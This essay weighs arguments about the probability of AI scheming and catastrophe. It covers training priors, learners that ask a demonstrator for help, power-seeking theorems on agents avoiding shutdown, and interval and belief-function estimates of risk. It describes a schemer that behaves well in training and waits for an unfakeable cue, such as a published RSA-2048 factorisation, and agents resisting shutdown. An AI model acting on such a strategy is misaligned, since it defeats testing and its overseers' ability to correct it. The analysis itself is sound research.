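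A network with one more layer can behave this way, and large language models can do far more. A single example is enough to show that a class of models can express a behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues provided one for hidden misbehaviour in 2024, when they trained language models to misbehave on a cue, so nobody can prove that language models can't express it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, points out that transformers, the networks behind language models, can in principle express any program, but that some programs would take far too much computation to learn. Representability therefore rules out very little for advanced systems, and most of the dispute is about which programs training favours and whether there is enough computation to learn them.

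Showing that a behaviour wouldn't score best in training is weaker evidence against the risk than showing that the model couldn't represent that behaviour, because training doesn't always reach the best-scoring behaviour. A model might pick up a wrong aim early, realise it is in training, and protect that aim by behaving well, even if an honest model would score slightly better.

### Two programs that fit the same data

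Suppose two programs fit all the training data. The intended program is 100 bits long and takes 10 steps to run, while the rival is 90 bits long and takes 40 steps. Similarly, a schemer might have a simpler aim than an honest model but have more reasoning to do on every run.

The data can't distinguish the intended program from its rival, so the choice depends on what else the training criterion penalises. If it penalises length alone, the rival has the lower penalty, 90 against 100. If it also adds one point for every step, the intended program has the lower penalty, 110 against 130. A measure introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the number of steps instead, which penalises slowness much less, so the rival is favoured again.

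| Penalty | Intended program | Rival | Same result as prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 90 | 1,024 to 1 for the rival |
| Length + log₂(steps) | 103.3 | 95.3 | 256 to 1 for the rival |
| Length + steps | 110 | 130 | 1,048,576 to 1 for the intended program |

The last column comes from giving each program a prior proportional to 2^(−penalty), so every extra point halves its prior. A 10-point difference then becomes odds of about 1,000 to 1, and a 20-point difference about 1,000,000 to 1. In this example, the million-to-one odds against the rival come only from the decision to penalize each step by one bit, though someone who stated them would sound extremely confident about AI. At a third of a bit per step, the two programs would tie.

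Conversely, any prior can be written as a penalty by taking its negative logarithm. Many developers add a penalty for large parameters to the score that training minimises. This penalty is mathematically equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, but developers use it because it improves results, and few have any view about how large a parameter is likely to be.

The equivalence is exact for comparing two programs, but a learner that picks the lowest penalty can behave very differently from one that samples from the prior. Suppose there is one intended program with a penalty of 110 and about a million (2^20) rivals, each with a penalty of 130. The sampler ends up with a rival half the time, while the learner that picks the lowest penalty always ends up with the intended program, however many rivals there are. The counting argument for scheming works only if training behaves at least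 somewhat like the sampler.

### Budgets of steps and examples

Real training usually limits the total number of steps rather than penalizing each one. An ordinary network performs the same number of operations on every input, whatever it is computing, so a program can use extra steps without penalty until the network runs out of layers. A limit of 30 steps rules out the 40-step rival, but a limit of 50 allows both programs, and if training selects between them by length, it will select the rival.

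A developer could therefore start with a small budget and raise it only until the model does its task well. In the toy example, the intended program appears at 10 steps and the developer stops there. For a real system, nobody knows how many steps a schemer needs, and a faster schemer might fit within the same budget. Hubinger has objected that choosing the fastest model that fits the data tends to produce a model that does badly on new examples. Models that write out long chains of reasoning have large budgets by design, so this protection probably weakens as developers allow longer reasoning.

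Limits on data work differently. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits. The probability that a program that is wrong on a fraction e of cases fits 10,000 randomly drawn examples is at most about exp(−10,000e). Multiplying these two numbers shows that, with at least 95% probability, every program of up to 100 bits that fits all the examples is wrong on less than 0.75% of new cases drawn in the same way.

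This guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's credences, and it is strong evidence that a program has learned something. But the rival program qualifies for it as easily as the intended one, because the guarantee covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the training examples. A schemer waits for a different kind of case, such as a real chance to escape.

### When the truth is not on the list

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if the learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one. For a Bayesian learner, this means the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero.

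Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives each a prior of 50%. The coin is actually fair, and 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads. The likelihood ratio is (0.24/0.21)^500, or about 10^29 to 1 in favour of 60%. The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly but is now almost certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, which is false.

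Adding hypotheses helps, but a learner that treats every possible world as equally likely can't learn anything, because some worlds agree with all the data so far and then contradict its predictions. A computer is also smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. Kosoy's approach uses hypotheses that describe only the parts of the world that the available computing resources can model.

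Realizability is easier to assume if a system only has to imitate one person, since the system can be larger than a model of that person. Michael Cohen relied on this in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a February 2021 post about a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. He was concerned that one of the system's hypotheses might itself be a planner with its own aims. Such a hypothesis could predict the demonstrator perfectly, gain influence over the system's actions, and then make a false prediction when that would do great harm.

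Cohen's learner keeps many hypotheses and asks the demonstrator for help when the plausible ones disagree. Suppose one plausible hypothesis gives the demonstrator a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, while another gives 50% to each. The learner uses the lower figure for each action, so it has a 50% chance of turning left, a 30% chance of turning right, and a 20% chance of asking for help. Cohen and his co-authors proved a limit on how likely the learner can make an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. They also proved that requests for help quickly become rare.

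### The price of asking

Paul Christiano was worried about how many questions the learner would need to ask. He described a case in which, on every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. This outlier is wrong on all decisions but one. On that one, only the outlier is correct, and following any of the others would lead to the same catastrophe. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time.

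In cases like this, the number of questions is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought this prior was probably below 2^(−10^14), far too small for the method to be practical. Cohen found the case preposterous as a description of the real world. He argued that ordinary data would rule out most wrong hypotheses almost immediately, and that the important quantity would then be the probability of the correct hypothesis relative to the treacherous ones.

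Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that makes this ratio explicit. In her simplified version, there are two possible actions and every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Let ε be an upper bound on the total prior probability of the malign hypotheses, and δ a lower bound on the prior probability of the correct one. The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. At each decision, it adds up the priors of the surviving hypotheses that favour each action. If one action leads by more than ε, or if all the survivors agree, the learner takes that action. Otherwise it asks, then discards every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

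This protects the learner because removing the malign hypotheses could change the lead by at most ε, so any action that leads by more would have won without them. Suppose ε is 5% and δ is 1%. The learner takes the first action if the remaining hypotheses favour it by 60% to 40%, but asks if the split is 52% to 48%. Each question removes almost half of the remaining probability at first, and later removes at least one hypothesis with a prior of 1% or more. With these figures, the learner asks at most 11 questions, however long it runs.

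In general, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for a demonstrator whose actions are fully predictable, but he gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more, which would allow about 10^30 questions. The human time needed therefore depends on the ratio between two priors, so this part of the resource question raises the same problem it was meant to replace.

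These priors are part of an algorithm, so its designers can change them. One of the worst malign hypotheses is that the learner's data come from a simulation run by someone who wants to influence its predictions. This hypothesis might be short, because it explains why the learner is in a position where its predictions matter. Kosoy proposed a prior that favours laws of physics with short descriptions, and easily computed rules for connecting those laws to what the learner observes. The simulation hypothesis would then lose much of its advantage. Christiano found the approach frightening, because an attacker could exploit any mistake in the prior. Kosoy thought that most mistakes would affect the malign and correct hypotheses about equally, and so would hardly change their relative probability.

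### Does an efficient learner have to be Bayesian?

Cohen suggested that more intelligent learners might make the problem disappear. Hubinger replied that the safety came from inefficiency. A Bayesian learner keeps a huge set of hypotheses and tracks how well each is doing, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network and finds whichever well-behaved model is easiest to reach. He expected developers to prefer gradient descent, the more efficient method, however much computation they had.

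Kosoy didn't accept the contrast. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, meaning that the number of examples it needs stays within a good bound for some sufficiently rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but compared it to picking the single most probable hypothesis. Kosoy suggested recovering the other hypotheses by training several networks from different random starts. Hubinger expected those networks to be too similar to reveal much, because models trained in the same way tend to behave alike.

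Kosoy and Cohen could both be right, because Kosoy's claim is about how well a learner predicts, while Cohen's guarantee also requires the learner to have a list of rival hypotheses to compare. A network could predict as well as a Bayesian without keeping such a list. Kosoy answers that a malign model must represent both the prediction it makes and the truth, so an algorithm powerful enough to find that model should also be able to find one that notices the ambiguity and asks. This is plausible for an ideal search, but gradient descent may find one of the two models far more easily than the other.

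Limited computation can also change which learning methods work. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* considers learners that try to predict how a sequence of zeros and ones continues. One method is to list the possible patterns from simple to complex and always predict with the first one that fits the sequence so far. Without computational limits, this method and Bayesian learning always succeed eventually if the true pattern is among a countable set of possibilities. Belot argues that strategies that work well without these limits can become severely limiting when the learner has to be a computer program. The Bayesian ideal is therefore an uncertain guide to the best feasible learner.

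Hubinger and Kosoy came closest to agreement on realizability. Kosoy had proposed training a predictor in many artificial worlds and rewarding it for answering only when it was confident. If the real world resembles another draw from the same set, nothing available to the model distinguishes training from use, so nothing would trigger misbehavior at any particular moment. After n runs without a failure, the risk of failure in the next run of the same length is roughly 1/n.

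Hubinger answered that a useful system will read text from the internet, which reveals the date and much else. It could wait, for example, until it reads that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Testers can't convincingly fake this cue, because the model can check the factors by multiplying them and the testers lack the computing resources to find the real ones. Kosoy took the objection to mean that realizability fails, not that deep learning is too unlike Bayesian learning. Hubinger agreed, and doubted that realizability would hold in practice.

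### Why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown

The best-known optimality result about dangerous AI concerns agents that seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues study agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can accept shutdown, which is a single state it never leaves, or enter a room with two states and stay in either one forever. The three states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and the optimal policy avoids it in the other four. The result is the same for any three different rewards. If the room has n states, avoiding shutdown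 is optimal in n/(n+1) of the orders.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could achieve across many possible goals. If each state's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown gives an agent an average of 1/2. A position from which it can reach and stay in either of two states gives 2/3, because the agent can choose the better one. Their main theorem extends this reasoning to environments where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leads to thousands of other outcomes. Surviving is therefore optimal for most ways of rewarding the player, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

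The theorem doesn't require anyone to have a credence about an agent's goals. But its "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and moving from "most rearrangements" to "probably" requires a prior that treats them as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, and later note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If designers make shutdown worth 3 whenever they ask for it, the four orders that favour resistance are still mathematically possible, but no one has built agents with those rewards.

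Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else. This conjecture is much closer to what people fear than the result about shutdown is.

### Trained agents

Richard Ngo objected that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and would need unlimited computation. He compared optimal policies to cheat sheets, which can produce the same answers as skill in simple cases but are different from it. Training might also be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing planners. Turner at first defended the theory, arguing that if most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a capable but imperfect agent should be able to notice this too. He later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that he had misdirected thousands of hours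 of his work on the theorems.

One response was to drop the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as which outcomes it rewards, can redirect its choices. If every setting that leads to shutdown can be changed in several distinct ways into one that avoids it, then settings that avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead to it. This result covers many more systems, including some that are far from optimal, but it is still a count of settings. How often developers or training produce each setting remains an open question.

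Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for the agent's training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals for which its behaviour in training was optimal, with each such goal equally likely. The agent then reaches a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and must choose whether to shut down.

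Rewards in the new states had no effect on training, so rearranging them gives another goal that fits training equally well. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, if the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, at least nine goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 90%.

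The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption of a random draw, which makes what an agent values in new situations unrelated to what it valued in training. Under the same assumption, the network trained on 992 addition problems would have got almost all new sums wrong, and it didn't. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifications they would like others to examine, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

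Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the count also depends on how one draws the map. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If nine states are outside Dreamland and 90 are inside, the best state is inside for 91% of rearrangements. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there, so developers could deal with the danger by building a Dreamland.

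That may seem silly because a sophisticated agent would presumably value all those states about equally and treat Dreamland much like shutdown. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and that includes the nine states outside. The theorem still holds, but the objection seriously weakens its use as a forecast.

Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that rearrangements of those values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. For example, he values helping an old woman across the street and abhors robbing her. If someone added blackmail, murder and many other crimes to the list, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. This is a good argument against counting rearrangements, but it doesn't show that training gives AI systems values like his, which is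 the point in dispute.

His positive evidence on that point is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands those reasons, so developers needn't spell out every exception to an instruction. But a scheming model would give the same answer, so its likelihood ratio for scheming is close to 1.

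Even an agent that seeks power in the theorem's sense might be harmless. The theorem defines power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and Thorstad notes that those goals could be saving whales or drinking green tea. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. A forecast of catastrophe depends on agents seeking power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which neither the theorem nor its extensions establish.

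*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of the idea. It accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this often fails to predict behaviour, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. One option might bring more money and another more freedom of movement, and which is better depends on what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which serves almost any goal better than the alternatives. The argument is therefore most relevant to future systems with opportunities that current ones lack, and those systems are also the hardest to test.

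### From a criterion to a credence

A researcher who is unsure how training works can weight these answers by her credences. Suppose she gives 50% to the hypothesis that training penalises only length and 50% to the hypothesis that it penalises length plus steps. In the toy example, the rival has a 99.9% probability under the first hypothesis and about a one-in-a-million probability under the second. Her overall credence in the rival is therefore almost exactly 50%. This figure comes from her uncertainty about the criterion, and the extreme odds have almost no effect on it.

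This uncertainty is much easier to reduce than uncertainty about scheming as a whole. Researchers could design a task with two solutions, one shorter and one faster, and count how often small networks trained on it find each one. They could then vary the number of layers to see when the more common solution changes. A clear result could move her credence for networks of that kind from 50% to near 0% or 100%. She would still have to judge whether the result holds for a model millions of times larger, whose solutions nobody designed.

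A proof can sometimes make that judgement unnecessary. If it shows that a class of models can't express a behaviour, or can't run it within the resource budget, the probability is zero at any scale the proof covers. Showing that a behaviour is possible doesn't determine its probability in the same way. Even if a model can express the behaviour within budget and it scores as well as the intended one, it might appear in nearly every training run or in one in a billion, depending on which of the reachable solutions training tends to produce.

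## Intervals and belief functions in place of one probability

Suppose a researcher proves that training can produce a scheming model, but has no idea whether it does so in most runs or in one in a billion. If she puts the probability that the next model will be a schemer at 50%, she gives the same figure she would give for a fair coin landing heads, even though she knows far more about the coin.

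A person can give two events the same probability, then revise one much more than the other when she gets evidence. Suppose one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and another holds 100 black and white balls in an unknown mixture. She gives a 50% probability to drawing black from either. She then draws ten balls from each urn, putting each ball back, and all of them are black. Her probability that the next ball from the known urn will be black is still 50%. If she began by treating every mixture in the unknown urn as equally likely, her probability for that urn is now 92%.

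Bayesians can represent ignorance about what is in an urn with ordinary probabilities, as long as they give them for the possible mixtures as well as for the next draw. But they may have no good reason to treat every mixture as equally likely, and for AI scheming it isn't even clear what would correspond to the mixtures.

### What 1% to 40% means

Someone who shares this doubt can use an imprecise probability, which is a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Each assignment obeys the probability axioms and changes with new evidence by Bayes' rule. The person considers one event more probable than another only if it has the higher probability under every assignment in the set.

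A person who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 1% to 40% is claiming that it is at least as probable as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100, and no more probable than drawing a red ball when 40 of the 100 are red. The person takes no position on how its probability compares with that of getting two heads in two coin tosses (25%). Wilson and colleagues, who also use such gambles to explain intervals, recommend stating, along with the interval, whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak.

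Wide intervals arise easily. If an analyst divides the path to disaster into five steps and gives each step a 40% to 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the probability of disaster ranges from 1% to 33%.

An interval looks like a measurement with a margin of error, so one might expect it to shrink as evidence accumulates. It often doesn't:

| Evidence | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
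| None yet | 1% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of 20 | 17% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1/20 | 0.05% | 3% |
| Ratio of 1/2 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end | 0.5% | 57% |

Strong evidence for disaster widens this interval from 39 percentage points to 76. Its two ends move like the percentages given by Anna and Ben, the imagined forecasters with different theories. Those percentages came together only if the evidence pushed both close to 0% or both close to 100%.

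In the last row, the evidence raises the probability under some assignments in the set and lowers it under others, just as Anna and Ben drew opposite conclusions from the news that a model had found many ways to attack software. For someone undecided between their theories, the same news would raise the top of the interval and lower the bottom.

Some Bayesians hold that a person with no relevant evidence should have a credence spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that this can make it impossible to learn from experience. If the set includes every prior between 0 and 1, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million raises each one, but a lower prior always takes its place, so the set as a whole doesn't change. Rinard also argues that the view conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence. For example, a person whose interval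 for a claim reaches 100% can't be more confident that two plus two is four than that the claim is true. Knowing nothing about AI would therefore be a poor reason to answer "0% to 100%".

### The case against precise credences

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that a single credence is often too arbitrary to be a reasonable belief. His main example is a pause in AI development, which could give safety research time to catch up. But the pause could also come too early, when models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to help, or it could bind careful developers while reckless ones continue. After weighing these possibilities, a person might be unable to say whether a pause would make catastrophe more or less likely.

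DiGiovanni holds that this isn't the same as thinking the two equally likely, and a little extra evidence shows why. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter in favour of a pause. Suppose the number rises to 40,000, and that this has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in favour of a pause reducing the risk. Someone at exactly 50% would move to 51.2% and should now think that a pause would probably help. Someone with an interval of 45% to 65% would move to 46% to 66% and still be undecided. Many people would surely stay undecided after a few thousand more signatures, which suggests that they were never at exactly 50%. But this doesn't rule out a precise credence, because someone at 51.2% might reasonably call that undecided too.

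His claim is about what people should believe, so it differs from advice to add a margin of error when reporting a number. He also isn't predicting that more thought would lead the person to a single figure in the interval, which might stay as wide as before.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that most people already accept some imprecision. Most of us would find it silly if a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. The friend could give the usual arguments for precise credences, that leaving out digits throws away information or that anyone without precise credences will lose money to a clever bookmaker, but these persuade nobody here. Clifton concludes that the only real question is how imprecise to be in a given case.

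One reader answered that 0.5 is just as precise as 0.50496847, since both are single numbers, and said the long figure seems silly because it suggests that the speaker's estimate would hardly change with more thought. Another reader said that an ideal reasoner would have all the digits and that people should try to approximate such a reasoner. The second answer works only if the evidence about tomorrow's weather supports one exact figure, which Clifton doubts. The first is stronger because it explains why the long figure seems odd without giving up single numbers.

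The main argument against intervals is based on betting. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a series of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. Suppose a woman gives a 20% to 80% chance that a company will release a new model by June. Someone offers her a ticket for 45p that pays £1 if it does, then another for 45p that pays £1 if it doesn't. Each ticket is worth anywhere from 20p to 80p to her, so she may refuse both, even though buying both would guarantee her a 10p profit. Anyone with a single probability would value at least one of the tickets at 50p or more and buy it.

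DiGiovanni answers that people with imprecise beliefs can still avoid plans that are certain to do worse than an alternative. Given her interval, the woman may refuse both tickets but doesn't have to, and she could make it a rule to buy the second if she has refused the first. This answer works for bets that she can see and remember. But her choices then depend on more than her current beliefs about the company.

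### Arbitrary ends and a number in the middle

Some Bayesians see no compelling reason to use sets of probabilities and consider them an ad hoc complication. Defenders reply by asking for a single prior on a question such as whether a superintelligence a thousand years from now will share the values of people alive today, and for a reason to prefer that prior to a slightly higher or lower one. Each side thinks the other has the burden of proof. Sets of probabilities do at least address a real difficulty, since two people with identical evidence about such a question could pick 5% and 20% and neither could show the other to be wrong.

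Choosing the ends of an interval is a more awkward problem. If 55% is arbitrary, then so are 45% and 65%, and DiGiovanni himself asks why the interval shouldn't run from 42% to 66%. He answers that the boundaries of a reasonable belief are vague and any exact interval only approximates them, but that an interval is still less arbitrary than a point. *A note against the maximality rule*, a 2026 reply whose title refers to a rule for making decisions with intervals, suggests that someone who doesn't know their own interval might as well give up on probabilities completely. This goes too far, because people can know that a man is tall without knowing exactly where tallness begins. Similarly, "more than 0.01% and less than 90%" could be a reasonable claim about extinction even if nobody can defend the exact limits. The reply is more convincing when a decision depends on the limits, because an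 arbitrary number then determines the decision, as it would have without the interval.

Another response is to average the figures in the interval, giving more weight to any that seem more plausible. DiGiovanni thinks these weights will often be as hard to justify as the original number. He thinks equal weights don't help, because the result depends on how the possibilities are described, as in Bertrand's paradox about random chords. For an interval from 1% to 40%, the average is 20.5% if every percentage point gets equal weight, but about 11% if every doubling does, so that 1% to 2% counts as much as 20% to 40%.

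Forecasting records give a better reason for single numbers, since precise forecasts of political events do better than chance. DiGiovanni points out that beating chance doesn't show that precise forecasts beat intervals, because a person who gives an interval isn't choosing a number at random. He also doubts that skill at forecasting politics carries over to a world with superintelligence. He is right about extinction, where nobody has a scored record, but his case is weak for ordinary forecasting, because a forecaster whose second digit is informative would lose information by reporting an interval ten points wide.

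People who want to keep one number can also describe how firmly they hold it. A commenter in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* suggests giving a probability along with the chance that eight hours of research would change its odds by at least a factor of two. A credence of 10% would have to rise to at least 18% or fall to 5% or below. Another commenter, in *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, argues that a weather forecaster who gives a 10% to 40% chance should either combine the analysis into one figure or state the conditions under which each end would be right. This is good advice for AI, because "1% if companies can detect scheming and 40% if they can't" gives a listener something to investigate that "1% to 40%" doesn't. The advice won't satisfy DiGiovanni in cases where the same uncertainty affects the conditional figures.

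Neither side seems close to persuading the other. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's wider view that we may have no idea whether our actions make the distant future better or worse. The competition received 76 essays, and the three judges said none had significantly changed their minds. Two of the judges were DiGiovanni and Clifton, so this is weak evidence of how well the view withstood the critiques.

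### A die with three hidden faces

Unlike an interval, evidence theory measures the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it, and treats the rest as ignorance. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) traces the theory to a 1967 paper by Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, and lists applications in medicine, defence and finance.

In May 2026 Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed using belief functions for AI risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Lohn asks what you can say about the chance of rolling a star.

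One face in six definitely has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. Two are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, which is one minus the Belief in a blank. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the three hidden faces. Lohn suggests 1/3 as a reasonable probability, because a third of the visible faces have stars. If you saw the hidden faces, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be equal.

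Lohn writes this as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who gives a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], meaning that the expert knows everything relevant and the rest is chance. The triplet might instead be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], meaning that there is hardly any evidence, but what there is points against catastrophe by three to one. Lohn is right that policymakers should want to know which of these an expert means.

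But in the second case the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, which could easily mislead the public, because people usually call a story very plausible when they are inclined to believe it. In Lohn's sense, the absence of catastrophe is even more plausible, at 99.9%. Lohn acknowledges that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policies.

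### Sharing a Belief at 25% and 0.1%

Lohn applies the triplets to the concerned and sceptical forecasters who began their long collaboration at 25% and 0.1%. He shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. He converts a triplet to a probability by dividing the certainty for an outcome by the sum of the certainties for and against it, which leaves out ignorance. For the die, this gives 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

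The formula assumes that what is hidden resembles what is visible. An alternative is to split the ignorance equally, as if each hidden face had an even chance of having a star. The die's probability would then be 1/6 plus half of 3/6, or 5/12. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance works like a 50% prior, but a reader who takes this to mean an equal split will get 5/12 rather than his 1/3. The two methods differ greatly when ignorance is high. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 25% by Lohn's formula and 49.9% with an equal split.

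| Group and conversion | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Lohn's formula | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned, Lohn's formula | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |
| Sceptical, equal split | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Concerned, equal split | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.499 | 25% | 50% |

The two groups can share a Belief under either conversion, so Lohn's point still holds. But with an equal split, the sceptics would have to claim to know almost everything that matters, whereas under Lohn's formula they could admit to knowing only half.

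Lohn's formula also gives an implausible result in a case he considers himself. He suggests that some experts who say 25% may really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which represents some evidence for catastrophe, none against and a great deal of ignorance. The formula turns this into a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 62.5%, which is more sensible but depends on the principle of indifference.

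Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, so the shared Belief is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks their reasons suggest that the two groups do not share one, because the concerned group cited evidence for catastrophe, such as more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics' reasons count as evidence against it.

### Combining two experts

Lohn uses the example of two witnesses to a murder to introduce how evidence is combined. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. This gives 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still happen to be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the two witnesses can't both be reliable.

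The probability that only Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. The probability that only Scarlett is reliable is 0.15, and the probability that neither is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.60, the probability that both are reliable, is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.20/0.40, or 50%, and the ignorance is 12.5%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as further ignorance, so the Belief is 20% and the ignorance is 65%.

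If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe, the combined result depends on what the other 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, catastrophe has no support only when both experts' evidence fails, so its combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. Its Plausibility is 1 because no evidence counts against it.

If the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule gives catastrophe 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and Yager's rule gives it 0.03. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

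| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, 30% trust | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% trust | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, 30% trust | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Logarithmic pooling, in the last row, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. It multiplies the square roots of the two experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the products to add up to 1, so the result falls between their figures. Applied to 15% and 20% without the discount for trust, it gives about 17%.

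### What the experts believed beforehand

Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042. This is true only if both experts started at 50%. In that case, the first expert's report of 15% implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, and the second expert's ratio is 0.25. Both found evidence against catastrophe, so together they should be more doubtful than either was alone. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 0.044, or a probability of 0.042.

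Suppose instead that both experts had started at 1%. Moving from 1% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 17, and moving from 1% to 20% takes about 25. If their evidence is independent, it multiplies the original odds by about 430, and the combined probability is 81%. The same two reports can therefore support 4% or 81%, depending on the experts' starting probabilities. Dempster's rule doesn't take those starting probabilities as an input, so an analyst who applies it to ordinary probabilities is implicitly assuming that both experts started at 50%.

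The rule is easier to justify if each expert reports only the weight of the evidence. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows that evidence supporting a claim to degree p, with the rest assigned to ignorance, has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p). The experts' 15% and 20% become ratios of 1.18 and 1.25, which multiply to 1.47. A Belief of 0.32 corresponds to the same ratio, so the two methods agree. A ratio of 1.47 is weak evidence, enough to raise a probability from 1% to 1.5%, or from 50% to 60%. If the probability was 1% before this evidence, a minister who read a Belief of 0.32 as a 32% chance of catastrophe would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

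Dempster's rule also requires independent evidence. If ten experts each report 15% support and 85% ignorance, the combined Belief is 80%. This would be absurd if all ten had read the same article, and AI researchers often have read the same articles. Combining the estimates from the 241 language models that put existential risk at about 10% would produce near certainty. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for shared evidence, and Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes a generalisation of Dempster's rule for sources that may not be independent. An analyst still has to judge how much the experts' evidence overlaps before choosing between the rules.

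### Pearl's criticism

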